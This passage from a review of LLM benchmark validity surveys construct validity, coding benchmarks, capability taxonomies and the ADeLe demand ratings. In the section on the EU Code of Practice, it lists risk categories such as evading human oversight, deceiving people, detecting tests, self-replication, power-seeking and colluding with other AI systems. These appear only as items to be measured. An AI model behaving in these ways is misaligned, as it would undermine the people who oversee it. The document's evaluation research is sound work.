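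The higher figure is slightly more likely to be right. A single method is used by 47.6% of benchmarks, so if every benchmark fits at least one method, the other 52.4% must each use two or more. The percentages for methods used alongside others should then add up to at least 104.8%. They add up to 110.2% with the higher figure but only 97.9% with the lower one. The lower figure could still be right if reviewers couldn't classify a few benchmarks. Either way, agreement between readers on the sampling method was only 0.122, so we can safely say only that convenience sampling is common.

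Designers also took at least some items from existing benchmarks in 42.6% of cases, as HELM's designers did with BoolQ. Bean and colleagues advise anyone who does this to document what the old dataset was for, explain any changes and compare scores on the old and new versions.

Even a good sample leaves uncertainty about the population. NIST, the American government's measurement institute, ran 22 language models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical method for estimating "generalized accuracy", meaning accuracy on the wider population of items and not just those in the test. The method can put error bars on that estimate, but it can't make a test representative of a different kind of task, such as an accountancy exam used to predict how well a model would handle helpline calls.

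### Measuring the concept and nothing else

The scoring rule determines which features of a response count. Exact match is the most common rule: 81.3% of benchmarks use it for at least some items, and 40.7% use nothing else. Language models judge responses in 17.1% of benchmarks, and human raters do so in 13.0%. Exact match is easy to apply and repeatable, but it only works for answers that have one correct form. A designer who starts from the scoring rule may therefore choose items, and in effect the concept being measured, to suit it.

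Scoring is also where unrelated abilities can do the most damage. In the part of their checklist most relevant to coverage, Bean and colleagues ask designers to measure only the phenomenon. About a fifth of the benchmarks (21.1%) require answers in a structured format, so their scores may also depend on how well a model follows that format. Long, complicated instructions can lower weaker models' scores more than stronger models', which exaggerates the difference in the ability the test is meant to measure.

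The reviewers suggest testing the unwanted ability separately. If a reasoning test requires facts about the world, the designer can first ask each model for those facts alone, and not count a wrong answer as a reasoning failure if the model lacked them. If the test has a strict format, the designer can check whether models can follow it on trivial questions, or allow a second attempt when only the format was wrong. For GSM8K, the reviewers would let a model answer with an arithmetic expression and have the scoring program calculate the result. The calculator that Cobbe and colleagues provided was only part of their experiment, so others who run GSM8K may leave it out.

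These remedies work best when the unwanted ability, such as formatting, is easy to separate from the one being tested. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning and existing knowledge can be hard to separate in tests of common sense. They also suggest rating how much each GSM8K problem demands of reading and of logic, which would at least show how much the problems mix the two.

Another useful check is to read the wrong answers after the models have run and identify what went wrong in each. If most errors on a reasoning test are reasoning errors, that supports the label. If most are misplaced brackets, the designer should change the test or the label. This seems like one of the easiest checks on the list, and GSM8K's designers didn't do it.

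### From results to a claim

Just over half of the papers (53.4%) offer some evidence that the benchmark measures what its designers intend. The reviewers applied a low standard, accepting, for example, designers' untested suggestions that a new design captures users' intentions better. In 35.2% of the papers, results are compared with those from other benchmarks of similar phenomena, which is closer to the evidence that Cronbach and Meehl wanted.

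Bean and colleagues also report that 31.2% of papers include a comparison with a more realistic setting, but the codebook shows that most of these papers made no such comparison. Reviewers judged 119 benchmarks to be realistic already, and found only 23 whose designers had compared the scores with results from a more realistic setting. For a medical benchmark, such a comparison would mean checking whether models with better exam scores are also more helpful to doctors at work.

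The review covers only conference papers, so it omits benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, some of which now feature prominently in announcements of new models. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) started from the announcements instead. In October 2026 they collected the nine coding benchmarks in the reports for Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and looked for the construct each was meant to measure. Two were published as blog posts, and one of these, FrontierSWE, contained too little information to analyse.

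Of the remaining eight benchmarks, only DeepSWE and SWE-bench Multilingual came with an explicit statement of what they are meant to measure. The researchers summarised both statements as software engineering capability. For the other six, one of the researchers inferred a label from the task descriptions, such as bug fixing, web development or command-line use (controlling a computer by typing text commands). SWE-bench Pro was labelled "software development capability" because its designers write that it captures the complexity and diversity of real software development.

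Seven of the eight benchmarks use a pass rate, the share of tasks on which a system's solution meets the acceptance criteria. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, drawn from 42 software projects. In each task, a system gets a real report of a problem and has to change the code to fix it. Automatic tests then check that the problem is gone and that everything else still works.

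A high pass rate here is good evidence that a system can resolve reported problems in existing code. Software engineers also work out what their clients need, design the overall structure of a program, review each other's code and maintain systems for years. Berndt and colleagues argue that test results on a finished repair may not show whether a system can do any of this. Somebody else has already noticed and described the problem, so the system does little to find out what people want. A repair can also pass every test but be so convoluted that the next engineer has to rewrite it. To claim that the benchmark measures software engineering ability, its designers would need tasks that cover these other activities, or evidence that systems that do well at repairs also do well at them.

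Some newer benchmarks cover more. SWE-Atlas has 124 tasks on answering questions about a codebase, 90 on writing tests and 70 on reorganising code without changing what it does. FrontierCode's designers want to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a change, so they also have a language model judge things like test quality and whether the change stays within its scope. A solution that fails any criterion they consider essential scores zero. These additions narrow the gap, but the language model's judgments need validation too.

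Berndt and colleagues say they haven't shown any of the benchmarks to be invalid. They didn't examine how the designers had validated them, and six of the labels are their own. It would therefore be unfair to accuse SWE-bench Pro's designers of failing to measure "software development capability", a phrase they may never have chosen, though they can fairly be criticized for leaving readers to supply one.

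### Benchmarks of everything

Broad labels were a bigger problem a few years ago. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues criticised the habit of treating a few datasets as measures of general ability. The title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything, but has a door to the outside marked "Everything Else".

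Raji and colleagues mainly examined ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, the predecessor of SuperGLUE. Both descend from a 1980s practice in which competing teams worked on a shared dataset and a referee scored their systems. That practice suited narrow jobs like transcribing speech, where people could see whether the data resembled the job. Raji and colleagues argued that it made no sense for "visual understanding" or "language understanding", which aren't specific jobs.

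They supported this by describing how the designers chose the contents. GLUE's designers informally asked colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals and filtered them largely on practical grounds, such as licensing and whether existing systems still had room to improve. The resulting benchmark did not systematically cover negation or how context changes what a speaker means. ImageNet took its categories from an English dictionary database built for another purpose, and a later analysis found that 45% of its images came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. In 2021, Microsoft announced that a model's better-than-human score on SuperGLUE was "an important milestone toward general AI".

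A finite sample can tell us a lot about a large population if somebody defines the population and samples it well. Raji and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that benchmarks can't measure general capabilities, however much anyone expands them, because any dataset is finite and specific. The same reasoning would rule out every test. The more damaging criticism of GLUE is that its designers had a list of tasks their colleagues found interesting, but no account of what the list was a sample of.

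Since then, designers have become more modest and more explicit, at least at the conferences that Bean and colleagues covered. Most papers there give at least a loose definition of what they measure, and very few make claims that go beyond it. Coding benchmarks have moved from isolated puzzles towards work on real projects, which is roughly in line with Raji and colleagues' recommendation to use concrete tasks with a clear context. But convenience sampling and reuse remain common, and "software engineering capability" is still a broad label for a set of code repairs, even if it is narrower than "language understanding".

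### Official guidance

Government bodies have started to ask for the same things. Keller, Steed and Bergman wrote *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. They observe that many evaluators don't state precisely what they measured. Their example is claims about mathematical reasoning that rest on a benchmark of accuracy at answering maths problems. They list how to establish construct validity as an open research question.

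In January 2026, the Center published a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft begins with defining an evaluation's objectives and selecting benchmarks, then covers running them and reporting the results. In August, NIST published a second draft for organisations that want to build their own tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), it sets out a four-stage method in which each test generates data tied to a concept the organisation wants to measure.

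The most specific advice on labels is in *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which connects government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* tells evaluators to define the construct precisely and in advance, acknowledge what they exclude, and keep separate components from confounding each other. Much of its wording closely follows Bean and colleagues' checklist, so it is better seen as official adoption of their advice than as independent support for it.

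Under the guidance, people who choose benchmarks that others built should record whether each one measures the construct directly, is only conceptually related to the objective, or predicts some outcome of interest. If the relation is only conceptual, they should gather evidence for it from subject experts and from analysis of how someone might use or misuse the system. The guidance also warns that automated scoring can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can mark.

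However, it leaves out tests of propensity and doesn't cover how to build a benchmark or interpret the results. An evaluator could follow every step and still give the final score a misleading label.

### Is it too early to define contested concepts?

All this advice depends on designers being able to define what they measure, and it may be too soon to define words like "reasoning", just as it would have been too soon to ask the first makers of thermometers for a theory of heat. A designer who has to provide a definition may pick whatever is easiest to score, and if the benchmark becomes popular, researchers may start to treat that definition as the meaning of the word.

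This is a real danger, but leaving out the definition doesn't avoid it. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two popular benchmarks of stereotyping, gave only a general idea of what a stereotype is. Crowdworkers had to rely on their own ideas, which may have conflicted about, for example, whether a true generalisation counts. One of the resulting items in CrowS-Pairs makes the true statement that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most people there are Muslim. The items still embodied particular definitions, but no one could inspect or dispute those before the test was in use.

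An explicit definition doesn't have to be final or complete. Wallach and colleagues expect designers to revise theirs when they run into practical difficulties, and others can still define the word differently from the same background concept. A designer can write that "reasoning" in this benchmark means finding the rule behind an unfamiliar sequence, without suggesting that reasoning consists of nothing else. If even that commits the designer to too much, Bean and colleagues recommend a negative definition, for instance that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning. This excludes some bad items without settling what reasoning is.

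The objection is more persuasive for exploratory work. Researchers sometimes collect tasks that are surprisingly hard for models before anybody knows what the tasks have in common, and requiring a definition then would add little. Liu and colleagues worry that the work of documentation could discourage people from building benchmarks, and that designers will fill in the worksheet as a formality. But a designer who isn't ready to define a capability can name the benchmark after its tasks and report the share that each model solved. Anyone who later wants to use those scores for a high-stakes decision, such as whether to release a model, will need to say which capability they think the tasks measure and find evidence for it.

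## Which classification schemes sort benchmarks by capability?

Reviewers who compare hundreds of benchmarks need a set of capabilities to sort them into, but no standard set exists. The sets in use take their categories from existing tests, theories of human thinking, descriptions of people's jobs, or the harms that AI might cause.

### Categories from existing tests

HELM, the collection that reuses the BoolQ questions, separates scenarios (what to evaluate) from metrics (which aspects of performance to measure), according to *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025). Besides its core scenarios, HELM has targeted evaluations of language, knowledge, reasoning, memorisation and copyright, disinformation, bias and toxicity. This list mixes capabilities, such as whether a model can write misleading text (disinformation), with propensities,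 such as how often it produces abusive text (toxicity).

The AI Verify Foundation's *Cataloguing LLM Evaluations* (2023) is broader. The foundation, which is based in Singapore, surveyed published tests and then asked what an organisation would want to know before building or deploying a language model. It arrived at five categories:

- General capabilities: understanding language, generating language, reasoning, knowledge, tool use, languages other than English, and handling long inputs.
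- Domain-specific capabilities: law, medicine and finance.
- Safety and trustworthiness: including toxicity, bias and robustness to unexpected inputs.
- Extreme risks: dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and alignment risks.
- Undesirable use cases: including misinformation and adult content.

One benchmark may belong to several categories. The foundation's example is a test of how readily a model produces adult content, which fits both "Undesirable Use Cases" and "Safety and Trustworthiness" because the same behaviour matters for two reasons. Vintar and colleagues note that BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks from more than 450 contributors, appears in almost every category of the catalogue. This is because its tasks differ so much from each other. Someone who sees BIG-bench listed under reasoning still has to find out which of its tasks belong there.

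Vintar and colleagues adapted the catalogue for European languages. They merged the headings for understanding and generating language, since answering a question or summarising a text involves both. They also added finer headings for style, conversation and pragmatics (how context affects meaning). They expect most benchmarks to need more than one label, so they recommend a database over a tree in which each benchmark has a single place.

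A list based on existing tests is easy to fill, but it reflects the interests of the people who built those tests. The 2023 catalogue has no heading for writing software among its general or domain-specific capabilities, though writing software has become one of the main uses of language models. Vintar and colleagues point out that the foundation hasn't updated the catalogue since.

### Categories from human psychology

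In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) instead base their categories on human abilities. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose thinking is at least as broad and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. Their ten domains come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, the three-level account of human abilities that Freiesleben proposed to borrow. Each domain contributes up to 10 points to a total score out of 100. The table includes the scores they gave GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025.

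| Domain | What it includes | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spelling | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating information | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0 |
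| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without inventing facts | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 |

The zero for long-term memory storage shows one benefit of basing a scheme on human abilities. A typical item in that domain tests whether the system can recall something it learned in a conversation the day before. The AI Verify catalogue covers handling long inputs, but none of its general capabilities involves remembering things from one day to the next.

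Each domain is split into weighted parts. In on-the-spot reasoning, for instance, induction (finding a rule) is worth 4 points, deduction 2, theory of mind (working out what other people know, believe or want) 2, planning 1 and adapting to unstated rules 1. Hendrycks and colleagues call the scheme a specification of tasks rather than a dataset. People can assess a system by hand or with the best benchmarks available at the time.

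*A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities in a standard version of the theory, and Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six of them. Five concern the senses and the body, such as smell, touch and physical coordination. The sixth appears to be specialised knowledge of a particular field. These omissions fit their stated aim of measuring cognitive abilities rather than sensors, limbs or know-how with economic value.

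Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, present a scheme from Google DeepMind that draws on psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science more widely. It has ten "faculties", of which eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means knowing about and controlling one's own thinking
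- executive functions, such as planning or suppressing a habitual response

The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they require several faculties at once. Solving a problem, for example, requires understanding it, recalling relevant knowledge, dividing it into smaller goals, planning the steps and carrying them out. The distinction between basic and composite faculties isn't very sharp. Working memory comes under executive functions, a basic faculty, even though Burnell and colleagues describe it as coordinating memory, attention and sometimes reasoning.

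They also propose a three-stage testing protocol. Evaluators first run the system on many tasks that each target a particular ability. The tasks should vary in format and difficulty, stay private so that no system can train on them, and go through an independent audit. Evaluators then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms in each faculty.

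The result is a profile with ten values and no total. A system below the human median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten would match at least half of the sample in each faculty. The paper's three profiles are of invented systems, so they don't yet show how the protocol works in practice. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are insufficient to carry out the protocol.

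### Categories from jobs

Benchmarks can be sorted by the parts of a job they test, which may matter more to an employer than how a model thinks. Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, did this at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia to help banks choose between models. The categories are 41 general work activities, such as "Getting Information" and "Operating Vehicles", from O\*NET, the American labour department's database of occupations. Hudson assigned 452 benchmarks to these activities, then assigned the activities to 38 areas of banking.

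Only 24 of the 41 activities have any benchmark. The other 17 are mainly physical or managerial, such as handling objects, coaching staff and negotiating. Hudson kept them in the scheme to make the gap visible, which is an advantage of taking categories from a source other than the benchmarks.

The 452 benchmarks come from one website that collects published scores, so an activity without a benchmark is one for which Hudson found none there. The entries also include several versions of the same test. For example, MMLU, an exam covering dozens of academic subjects, appears as "mmlu", "mmlu-base" and "mmlu-chat", among others.

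A bigger concern is that the sorting depends on its maintainer's judgement. Hudson made 1,750 assignments, nearly four for each benchmark. "Processing Information" has 328 benchmarks, almost three quarters of the total, so readers learn very little about a benchmark from that label. WMDP, a test of knowledge that could help somebody build weapons, counts towards "Assisting and Caring for Others". "Inspecting Equipment, Structures, or Materials" has 107 benchmarks, including MathVista, a set of mathematical problems with pictures.

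A stricter reviewer would probably find fewer than 24 activities covered, and a more generous one might find more. For example, Hudson doesn't count Vending-Bench 2, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business, towards "Monitoring and Controlling Resources", which has no benchmarks.

Hudson calls the assignments a candidate mapping rather than a validated ground truth. The paper's statistical checks show that the ranking of models changes little when benchmarks get different weights (the correlations between rankings exceed 0.90), but they don't test whether the assignments are right. Using a public standard like O\*NET makes the assignments easier to check, because other people can sort the same benchmarks independently and compare results.

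### Categories from risks

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess the systemic risks of their most capable general-purpose models. To help companies comply, 13 independent experts wrote a voluntary code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists possible sources of systemic risk, including 14 capabilities and 10 propensities. Earlier drafts listed 13 and 9. Some studies that count benchmark questions under these headings, such as Bench-2-CoP, used a draft.

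The 14 capabilities in the final text are:

- offensive hacking
- acquiring chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or similar weapons
- seriously and persistently infringing fundamental rights
- manipulating, persuading or deceiving people
- operating autonomously
- learning new tasks
- planning, forecasting or strategising over long periods
- reasoning about itself, including knowing when someone is testing it
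- evading human oversight
- replicating, improving or modifying itself
- automating AI research
- processing several kinds of input, such as text and images
- using tools
- controlling physical systems

The propensities include misalignment with human intent or values, making things up, discriminatory bias, unreliable performance, lawlessness, seeking power, and colluding with other AI systems. Deception appears in both lists, so the experts explicitly draw a distinction that is unclear in HELM's list.

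The capabilities on the list differ widely in kind. Processing images is harmless in itself and matters mostly because it contributes to other things. Evading oversight probably requires long-term planning and some reasoning about oneself, which are listed separately, but the experts don't say how the capabilities depend on each other. They also call the lists non-exhaustive. A third list covers circumstances such as the number of users and the level of human oversight, which no benchmark of the model alone could measure.

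### What the schemes do differently

| Scheme | Source of the categories | Main categories | Several labels for one benchmark? | Are some categories built from others? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Foundation | Published tests and organisations' needs | 5 | Yes | Not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | One theory of human abilities | 10 | Each test belongs to one domain | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Several sciences of the mind | 10 | Each test should target one ability | Yes, two of the ten |
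| Hudson | Descriptions of jobs | 41 | Yes | Areas of banking combine activities |
| Code of Practice | Possible harms | 14 capabilities, 10 propensities | Not stated | Not stated |

Broad categories are easy to cover. Almost any difficult test could go under "reasoning", so a reviewer may find 50 benchmarks in that category but none on planning or theory of mind. Narrow categories expose such gaps, but they require finer judgements about what each benchmark measures, so reviewers are likely to disagree more often.

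Allowing several labels is realistic because most items require more than one capability. But it can make a small set of tests look comprehensive, since one benchmark can fill several rows of a table. In Hudson's scheme, a benchmark listed under three activities counts toward all three scores, with no correction for the repetition. ADeLe instead rates how much of each capability an item requires, using 18 scales.

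The meaning of a result depends on whether some capabilities are built from others. If problem solving combines planning, reasoning and memory, a system that solves a problem has shown at least some of each, unless it used a shortcut. A system that fails may lack any one of them, so Burnell and colleagues want tests that isolate the basic faculties as well as tests that combine them.

### Two items in four kinds of scheme

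Suppose one item is a coding task like those in SWE-bench Multilingual. A system gets a calendar program's code and a report from users that the program shows their meetings an hour late after the clocks change. The system passes if its fix passes automatic tests. The other item is a question about a false belief. Priya leaves her keys in a drawer and goes out, and Tom then moves them to a coat pocket. The question is where Priya will look first, and the right answer is the drawer.

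The keys question belongs under reasoning in the AI Verify catalogue, because that heading explicitly includes social interactions. The calendar repair has no obvious place. A reviewer would probably put it under reasoning too, as HELM does with tests of writing code, or perhaps under tool use if the system runs the program while working on it.

Hendrycks and colleagues would also class the keys question as a reasoning item, because they place theory of mind in that domain. But the calendar repair doesn't fit any of their ten domains. The domains exclude specialised know-how, and on-the-spot reasoning is supposed to involve problems that people can't solve with learned routines, but much of programming consists of such routines. A benchmark with a thousand such repairs would therefore cover none of the domains, even though an employer could learn a lot from it.

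Burnell and colleagues put theory of mind under social cognition, so the keys question counts as a social cognition item rather than a reasoning item. The calendar repair involves perception to read the code, memory for knowledge of the programming language, generation to write the new code, and problem solving to work out what to change. They want tests of the basic faculties to isolate one ability, so the repair would be a poor test of perception, memory or generation, but a reasonable test of problem solving.

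Hudson lists SWE-bench Multilingual under "Working with Computers", "Making Decisions and Solving Problems", "Processing Information" and an activity about drafting and specifying technical equipment. Elsewhere, the paper uses broader categories and places SWE-bench only under "Coding". The closest benchmark to the keys question in Hudson's catalogue is Social IQa, a multiple-choice test about everyday social situations. Its labels include "Establishing and Maintaining Interpersonal Relationships" and "Thinking Creatively", but predicting where Priya will look is weak evidence of either.

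Neither item directly tests any of the 14 capabilities in the Code of Practice. Repairing a calendar takes some of the skills needed for hacking or automating AI research, but the item isn't scored on either. The keys question relates to deception, which the experts define as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. It tests whether a system can recognise a false belief, which would help it deceive people, but not whether it can create one.

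Imagine a test suite with 100 items of each type. A reviewer using the AI Verify catalogue could correctly report 200 reasoning items, while a reviewer using the domains of Hendrycks and colleagues could correctly report 100 reasoning items and 100 that cover none of the domains. In the DeepMind scheme, the suite would mainly cover the two composite faculties. If the items received the same labels as SWE-bench Multilingual and Social IQa, it would cover at least seven of the 41 work activities. Under the Code, it would cover either no capabilities or several, depending on whether the reviewer accepts incidental and indirect links. The claim that the suite "covers reasoning" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which scheme the reviewer used.

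The choice of scheme also affects which gaps people notice. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a $200,000 competition to design tests for the five faculties where tests are most lacking: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. A reviewer using the AI Verify catalogue might not notice the shortage of social tests, because they share a heading with the many benchmarks of mathematical and legal reasoning.

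### Should the categories come from human psychology?

For more than a century, psychologists have given people different tests and studied which scores rise and fall together. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) reports that nearly all major IQ tests have adopted the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory over the past three decades. A reviewer who uses the theory can therefore also use many tests that psychologists designed to isolate particular abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues value such tests because a model may pass a more general one by using a strength to make up for a weakness.

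Human categories also let researchers compare models with people, and nobody invented them to make a particular AI product look good. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests for AI and how to weight them. Researchers need to disclose those decisions because they made them with AI in mind.

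The decisions can change the result a great deal. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses the same theory but keeps only five domains. Four are cognitive (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning), and the fifth is sensorimotor ability, which includes controlling movement. The overall score is

$$G = 0.5 \times \text{average of the four cognitive scores} + 0.5 \times \text{sensorimotor score}$$

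A model with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would therefore score only 50%. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical abilities, so being unable to move would not lower the same model's score in their scheme.

The theory also doesn't determine whether to average scores across domains. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* points out that in people, an extreme deficiency in one domain typically causes significant impairment. With averaging, GPT-5's inability to store new memories lowered its score by only 10 points out of 100.

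Schemes based on psychology also disagree about where abilities belong. Hendrycks and colleagues treat mathematics and speed as separate domains. Burnell and colleagues divide mathematics between reasoning and problem solving, and don't count speed as a faculty because it partly depends on hardware and network connections.

More fundamentally, human categories may not suit machines, an objection that also applies to Freiesleben's proposal. Burnell and colleagues accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to AI, and that AI systems already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. They added a category for perceiving text directly, which people can't do without sight, touch or another sense. They also avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term, a distinction that may be specific to human brains. Hendrycks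 and colleagues keep a similar distinction, but they include generating short videos under visual processing, which is not a standard part of human IQ tests.

The same test can measure different capabilities in a person and a model. A question about a historical event tests a person's memory in an exam hall, but a model with internet access may look up the answer. Burnell and colleagues mention this problem and leave evaluators to deal with it test by test.

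Their general defence is that the scheme describes what a system can accomplish, not how it does so. "Attention" then names a group of tasks, and it doesn't matter much whether a model has anything like human attention. This seems a reasonable answer to the objection, but it gives up some of the appeal of the human categories, because the evidence that those tasks belong together came from people. Researchers would have to show that they also belong together for models.

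They would also have to show that the categories matter outside the laboratory. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that can't plan to struggle with long tasks, but say that such relationships still need to be shown empirically. They leave propensities out of the scheme and recommend testing any system on the work it will do. So human categories are good for comparing models with people and for finding abilities that nobody has tested, but they are a poor substitute for O\*NET or the Code for judging whether a model can do a particular job or cause a particular harm.

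## How are individual items matched to capabilities?

A single label for a whole benchmark hides the differences between its items. One question in a "reasoning" benchmark may require several steps of logic while another only requires recalling a fact, so an average score over both is hard to interpret. If researchers label each item separately, they can count how many items require a capability and group similar items from different benchmarks.

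*Measuring the Occupational Impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) uses a list of 14 cognitive abilities and marks each one as needed or not needed for a given task. The tasks are fairly general and come from worker surveys, occupation databases and AI benchmarks, so a single list connects what people do at work with what researchers test.

A yes-or-no mark doesn't show how much of an ability a task needs. Predicting where Priya will look for her keys and predicting how six bluffing diplomats will respond to one another both require some understanding of other people's beliefs, so both would get the same mark. Yet a model could easily manage the first and fail the second. Almost every written question also requires some reading, so a "yes" for reading comprehension hardly distinguishes one item from another.

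### Rating how much an item demands

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) replaced the yes-or-no mark with a demand level, a rating from 0 to 5+ of how much of a capability an item requires. Their rubrics for 18 scales describe every level and give three example items for each. They call the collection of rated items ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026 under the same title, with a long supplement (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026).

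They kept seven of the abilities that Tolan and colleagues had used, dropping those that can't be tested with text, such as hearing, and split some of the seven to make 11. Then they added scales for knowledge and for two things that make items harder without requiring more of any ability.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
| Cognitive abilities (11) | Attention and search; understanding language; expressing ideas; forming concepts; identifying relevant information; regulating one's own thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; modelling other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
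| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities; everyday knowledge |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in tests); volume (how long a competent person would need) |

Volume is on the list because designers often make a benchmark harder by putting more into each item. Suppose an item has ten easy sums and gives credit only if all ten are right. A system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will pass only about 60% of such items, though no single sum takes more arithmetic skill. A separate score measures how hard an item is to guess, and is 75% for a question with four options.

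The levels are meant to be comparable between scales. Roughly, an item is at level *l* if a random sample of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people has at least a 95% chance of including someone who can answer it, but a sample a tenth of that size does not. If a share *p* of people can answer an item, the chance that at least one of *n* people can is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This reaches 95% for 1,000 people when *p* is about 0.3%, and for 100 people when *p* is about 3%, so between about 0.3% and 3% of people can answer a level 3 item.

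The researchers set the levels using education statistics and their own judgement, rather than by giving the items to thousands of people, and the results don't always fit the definition. For example, they suggest that a question like the one about Priya's keys may be level 4 for modelling other minds. By the definition, at most 0.3% of people should be able to answer a level 4 question, but most five-year-olds can answer this one. It's therefore safer to use the levels to rank items within a scale than to compare a 4 on one scale with a 4 on another.

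### A language model as annotator

Zhou and colleagues built the collection mostly from benchmarks in the 2024 proceedings of six AI conferences. They wanted tests that were still difficult (models of GPT-4's standard had to score below 75%) and that a language model could mark reliably. From an initial 21,996 items, they removed those that seemed to have wrong answers or ambiguous wording, along with some on which two automatic graders disagreed. This left 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks.

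OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each item on each scale, producing 289,944 ratings in total. For each rating, it received the rubric and the item, reasoned step by step and gave a number. To check these ratings, five people rated a sample of 900 items, 50 for each scale, with three people rating each item. All five were among the paper's authors. They then met to discuss any item on which their highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart, and settled the others by majority vote.

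The researchers measured agreement with an index called *r*<sub>WG</sub>, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that would result from picking levels at random:

$$r_{WG} = 1 - \frac{\text{variance of the ratings}}{\text{variance of random ratings}}$$

For six levels, the variance of random ratings is (6² − 1)/12, or about 2.92. Ratings of 2, 3 and 3 have a variance of 0.33, so they score 0.89. Ratings of 2, 3 and 4 score 0.66.

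In the preprint, average agreement is 0.83 among the people before their meeting and 0.86 between their consensus and GPT-4o. One passage calls the second figure a Spearman correlation, which measures whether two sets of ratings put the items in the same order, but the preprint's methods section and the *Nature* supplement both report it as *r*<sub>WG</sub>. The supplement adds results for two other annotators, DeepSeek-V3 (0.83) and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B (0.74), so the method doesn't depend on one company's model.

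GPT-4o could average 0.86 and still differ from the consensus by one level on a large share of the items, because the usual formula gives a score of 0.83 to two ratings one level apart. The ratings are probably good enough to separate trivial demands from heavy ones, but we should be cautious about conclusions that depend on whether a benchmark's items are mostly at level 3 or level 4.

Some of the disagreements were larger. GPT-4o gave a question about the results of fertilisation a 4 for knowledge of the applied sciences, while the human raters gave it a 0, presumably because the rubrics put biology under the natural sciences. On the scale for knowing the limits of one's knowledge, GPT-4o rated a question about a ball rolling inside a cone two levels higher than they did. The supplement lists several gaps of two or more levels on an item's most demanding scale, and GPT-4o gave the higher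 rating in all of them. This may partly result from how the researchers chose the cases, because the most demanding scale appears to be the one that GPT-4o rated highest. Still, it's a reason to check whether GPT-4o tends to overrate demands.

GPT-4o was also one of the 15 models that the researchers tested on these items, so it might have rated items as hard because it couldn't do them. They found little sign of this. Across the 18 scales, the correlation between its failures and its disagreements with the human raters averaged −0.06, though it ranged from −0.35 to 0.38 on individual scales, each with only about 50 items.

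### What the ratings reveal about benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues judge a benchmark's label by its sensitivity and specificity, which they define differently from the medical terms. A benchmark is sensitive if its items cover a wide range of demand on the capability it is supposed to measure, and specific if they demand little of anything else. In Messick's terms, poor sensitivity is a kind of construct underrepresentation, and poor specificity creates a risk of construct-irrelevant variance.

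Many of the 20 benchmarks fail to meet one of the two criteria. A set of 408 civil service exam questions, labelled as a test of logical reasoning, also places considerable demands on nearly every other scale, apart from spatial reasoning and expressing ideas. A "reasoning" test from the LiveBench collection, intended to measure only logical and spatial reasoning, has a similar problem. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) are insensitive, because their items cover only a narrow range of demand. But none of the 18 scales measures reasoning about time, so this verdict must depend on related scales such as logical reasoning. A dedicated scale would make it more convincing.

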